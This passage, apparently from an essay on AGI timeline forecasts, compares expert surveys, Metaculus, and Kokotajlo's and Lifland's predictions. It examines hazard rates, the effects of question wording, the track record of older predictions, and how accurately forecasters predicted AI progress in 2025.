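The chance of AGI arriving per decade falls late in the century mainly because AGI will probably have arrived already. The hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not come before, hardly changes. A constant rate of 2.15% a year would give a 25% chance by 2039, 41% by 2050, 57% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, while the panel's figures are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The experts' combined forecast therefore makes the present very unusual compared with 1800, but AGI is about as likely to arrive in a given year now as in 2060, if it has not arrived by then.

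However, the combined figures may not show what individual experts think. If one expects a peak in 2030, another in 2045 and a third in 2070, each believes in a special period, but the average of their forecasts looks flat.

Kokotajlo's forecast has a clear peak. Ord breaks down an early 2026 version of it by American presidential term. For the years after 2037, the table uses Kokotajlo's estimate of a 10% chance that this level of AI is more than 25 years away.

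| Period | Chance in the period | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 11% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 15% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 10% |
| 2037 to 2051 | about 14% | 6% |

Ord's own forecast has a similar but lower peak. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in the next five years, which is a hazard of around 4% a year. His other figures imply more than 6% a year from then until 2038 and less than 2% a year on average over the following nine decades.

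A forecaster's hazard rate can fall because he expects progress to slow or because he would lose confidence in his own theory after years of waiting. Kokotajlo's published percentages fit both explanations.

The institute also asked about the size of AI's effects, using forecaster Nate Silver's scale. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together these make a 35% chance of a change large enough to count as transformative, or about 3% a year. That is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers. Averages are more sensitive than medians to a few very high answers, which may explain part of the gap. Some experts may also expect AI to transform the world before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

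### How the dates have moved

The next table shows when each source expected even odds. The last two rows use the April changes and the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's views in Lifland (2026), *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The Metaculus dates for 2022 and 2023 are from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| Source | Before 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | Early 2025 | 2026 |
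|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, every task | 2061 (in 2016) | 2060 | 2047 | | |
| Metaculus | about 2070 (in 2020) | 2057 | 2031 | 2031 | 2033 |
| Kokotajlo | 2070 (in 2018), 2029 (in 2021) | 2027 (in December) | 2027 | 2028 | December 2030, then mid-2029 |
| Lifland | 2060 (in 2021) | 2050 | 2038 (in January 2024) | 2031 | January 2035, then mid-2033 |

Forecasts changed by far the most between 2018 and early 2025. On Metaculus, nearly all of the change had happened by 2023, and since then the forecast for AGI has stayed about six to eight years away. Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from 52 years in 2018 to two and a half in January 2025, then rose to five a year later.

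A forecast can be consistent even if its date keeps moving back. Someone who believes the chance of AGI is 10% every year should always put the date for even odds about six and a half years away, however long they have already waited. The Metaculus figures imply a yearly chance of roughly 8 to 10%. At that rate, three years without AGI would have had a probability of more than 70%, so they are only slight evidence against the forecast.

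Several newspapers treated later dates as a retreat, reporting in early 2026 that *AI 2027* had delayed its predicted disaster. Lifland complained that they compared an old most likely year with a new median. The two can differ a great deal. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of the event happening by then. Commenters on Ord's essay asked why the scenario used 2027 when its lead author's median was already 2028. The reply was that 2027 had been his median when the writing began, and changing the year would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft.

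### The effect of wording

Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers how many years it would take for the event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They asked the other half how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

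The choice between tasks and jobs mattered much more. Some of the researchers were asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance by 2116, almost seventy years later than the date for tasks. But an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, though the people asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs such as surgery.

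The answers about AI research have the same problem. As 80,000 Hours points out, the researchers gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s, but a median chance of only 5% that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These answers cannot both be right, since AI research is one of those tasks.

Each researcher in the survey gave three pairs of years and probabilities. To draw a single curve, the analysts had to fit a distribution to each person's answers and then combine the results. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) stresses that both steps involve judgment. For example, if half the respondents were sure AI would come by 2035 and half were sure it would not come before 2100, an averaged curve would show a 50% chance by 2035, even though no respondent believed that.

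An earlier question from the Forecasting Research Institute had a more serious problem. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of AI, then the institute reported the average answer as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the two differ. If every panelist is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", the average answer is 25%, even if every panelist also thinks rapid progress is impossible and expects that quarter to misjudge it.

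The 2026 AGI question asks for the probability that panelists will agree that AGI exists. They could disagree for years, because capabilities grow gradually and definitions are vague. Ord compares this to hikers climbing into a cloud, who can tell when they are well inside but not exactly when they entered. In February, an article in *Nature* argued that the best AI already counted as AGI.

The wording of the questions therefore makes the exact dates unreliable, but it does not explain the change from 2022 to 2023, because the researchers answered nearly identical questions in both years. Even the later of the two dates from the 2023 survey was 34 years away, closer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

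### Older predictions

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to Turing's time. Over a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like other people's, and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed. If people in the 1960s and the 2000s both expected AI in about twenty years, we can learn very little from their predictions about when it will arrive.

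This range is comfortable for forecasters because a date twenty years away is close enough to justify research funding and far enough away that few people will remember who proposed it. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put even odds 24 years away, and the institute's experts in 2026 gave a median that was also 24 years away, assuming AGI comes this century. These dates may still be right, but we have less reason to rely on them because they fall in this range. The forecasts from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project no longer do, so habit cannot easily explain them.

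Another suspicion is that people predict that technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had noticed that colleagues who hoped to move their minds into computers expected this to become possible shortly before they would die. The journalist Joel Garreau had made a similar observation.

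Armstrong and Sotala compared predictions of AI with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no tendency to pick dates near the end of the forecaster's own life. If there were one, a 30-year-old would tend to name a date about fifty years away and a 65-year-old a date about twenty years away. Most predictions will fall within the forecaster's lifetime even without such a tendency, since a 40-year-old who says "twenty years" can expect to be alive then. Wishful thinking may still affect forecasts in other ways.

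Individual predictions have had mixed results. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by 2000, but none was. Vinge's range, based on computer hardware, is 2005 to 2030, so it is still open. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is later than most of the Metaculus forecasts, although his critics long regarded him as an extreme optimist.

### Evidence or shared enthusiasm

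Forecasters may have recently moved to earlier dates because they learned something from systems such as ChatGPT, or because people who read the same websites and attend the same conferences became excited together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the agreement between surveys, prediction platforms and computing models as a stronger signal than any one of them. But the field has no record of resolved AGI forecasts, and the methods are less independent than they look.

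Forecasters learn from one another directly, so a survey can count one person's opinion several times. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and another researcher. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to what employees of AI companies predict. One commenter on Ord's essay tries to publish estimates that depend little on other people's views, to avoid "deference cascades".

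The best evidence that these forecasts don't reflect enthusiasm alone is that they have moved in both directions. Investment in AI grew enormously during 2025, yet the forecasts from Metaculus, Kokotajlo and Lifland all moved later, which would be unlikely if excitement were driving them. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model. In early 2026 he and Kokotajlo moved their dates earlier again because new models were completing longer programming tasks than they had expected.

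We can also check forecasts about nearer events. At the end of 2024, 421 people began predicting how AI would develop during 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task by 2030, so they were unusually likely to overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with what happened.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
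|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning problems (RE-Bench, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
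| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Overall, these enthusiasts did not overestimate what AI could do, and they underestimated AI revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure and threefold growth, the forecast would have been only $19 billion. They greatly overestimated public concern.

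More cautious groups have made larger errors in forecasting capabilities. In 2022, AI researchers thought that AI would not be able to write simple Python programs until about 2027. In 2023 they moved the date to 2025, but 80,000 Hours notes that AI may already have been able to do it that year and certainly could by 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated the pace of progress. In April 2026, the best AI on METR's test had 80% reliability on software tasks that take people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The same experts thought eight hours would take until 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours requires fewer than one and a half doublings, which would take less than ten months at METR's older rate of one doubling every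 seven months.

The move to earlier dates was at least partly a correction, because forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with clear answers. But faster progress on those tasks doesn't show how much further AI has to go. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Ege Erdil can agree with Lifland about next year's test scores and still expect AGI decades later, because he thinks the tests are weaker evidence of how much work remains.

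The AI Futures Project has tried to check its whole *AI 2027* scenario against events, not only test scores. It estimates that progress has run at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario was right that AI would automate a great deal of programming by early 2026, but apparently wrong that China would combine its main AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. The group estimates that an automated coder could arrive in mid-2027 if events continue at three-quarters of the scenario's pace. Most of the scenario's dramatic acceleration comes after the period checked so far, so a good match with its early events only weakly supports its later predictions.

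The next few years will provide only limited evidence about which forecast is better. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast gave a 63% chance of AI matching the top experts by January 2033, while the panel's hazard rate implies about an 11% chance of AGI by then. If we treat these as the same event, its arrival by that date would favor Kokotajlo's forecast by a Bayes factor of about 6, while its absence would favor the panel's by only 2.4. Someone who finds the two forecasts equally believable today would therefore, after more than six years without AGI, give the panel's a 71% chance of being the better one.
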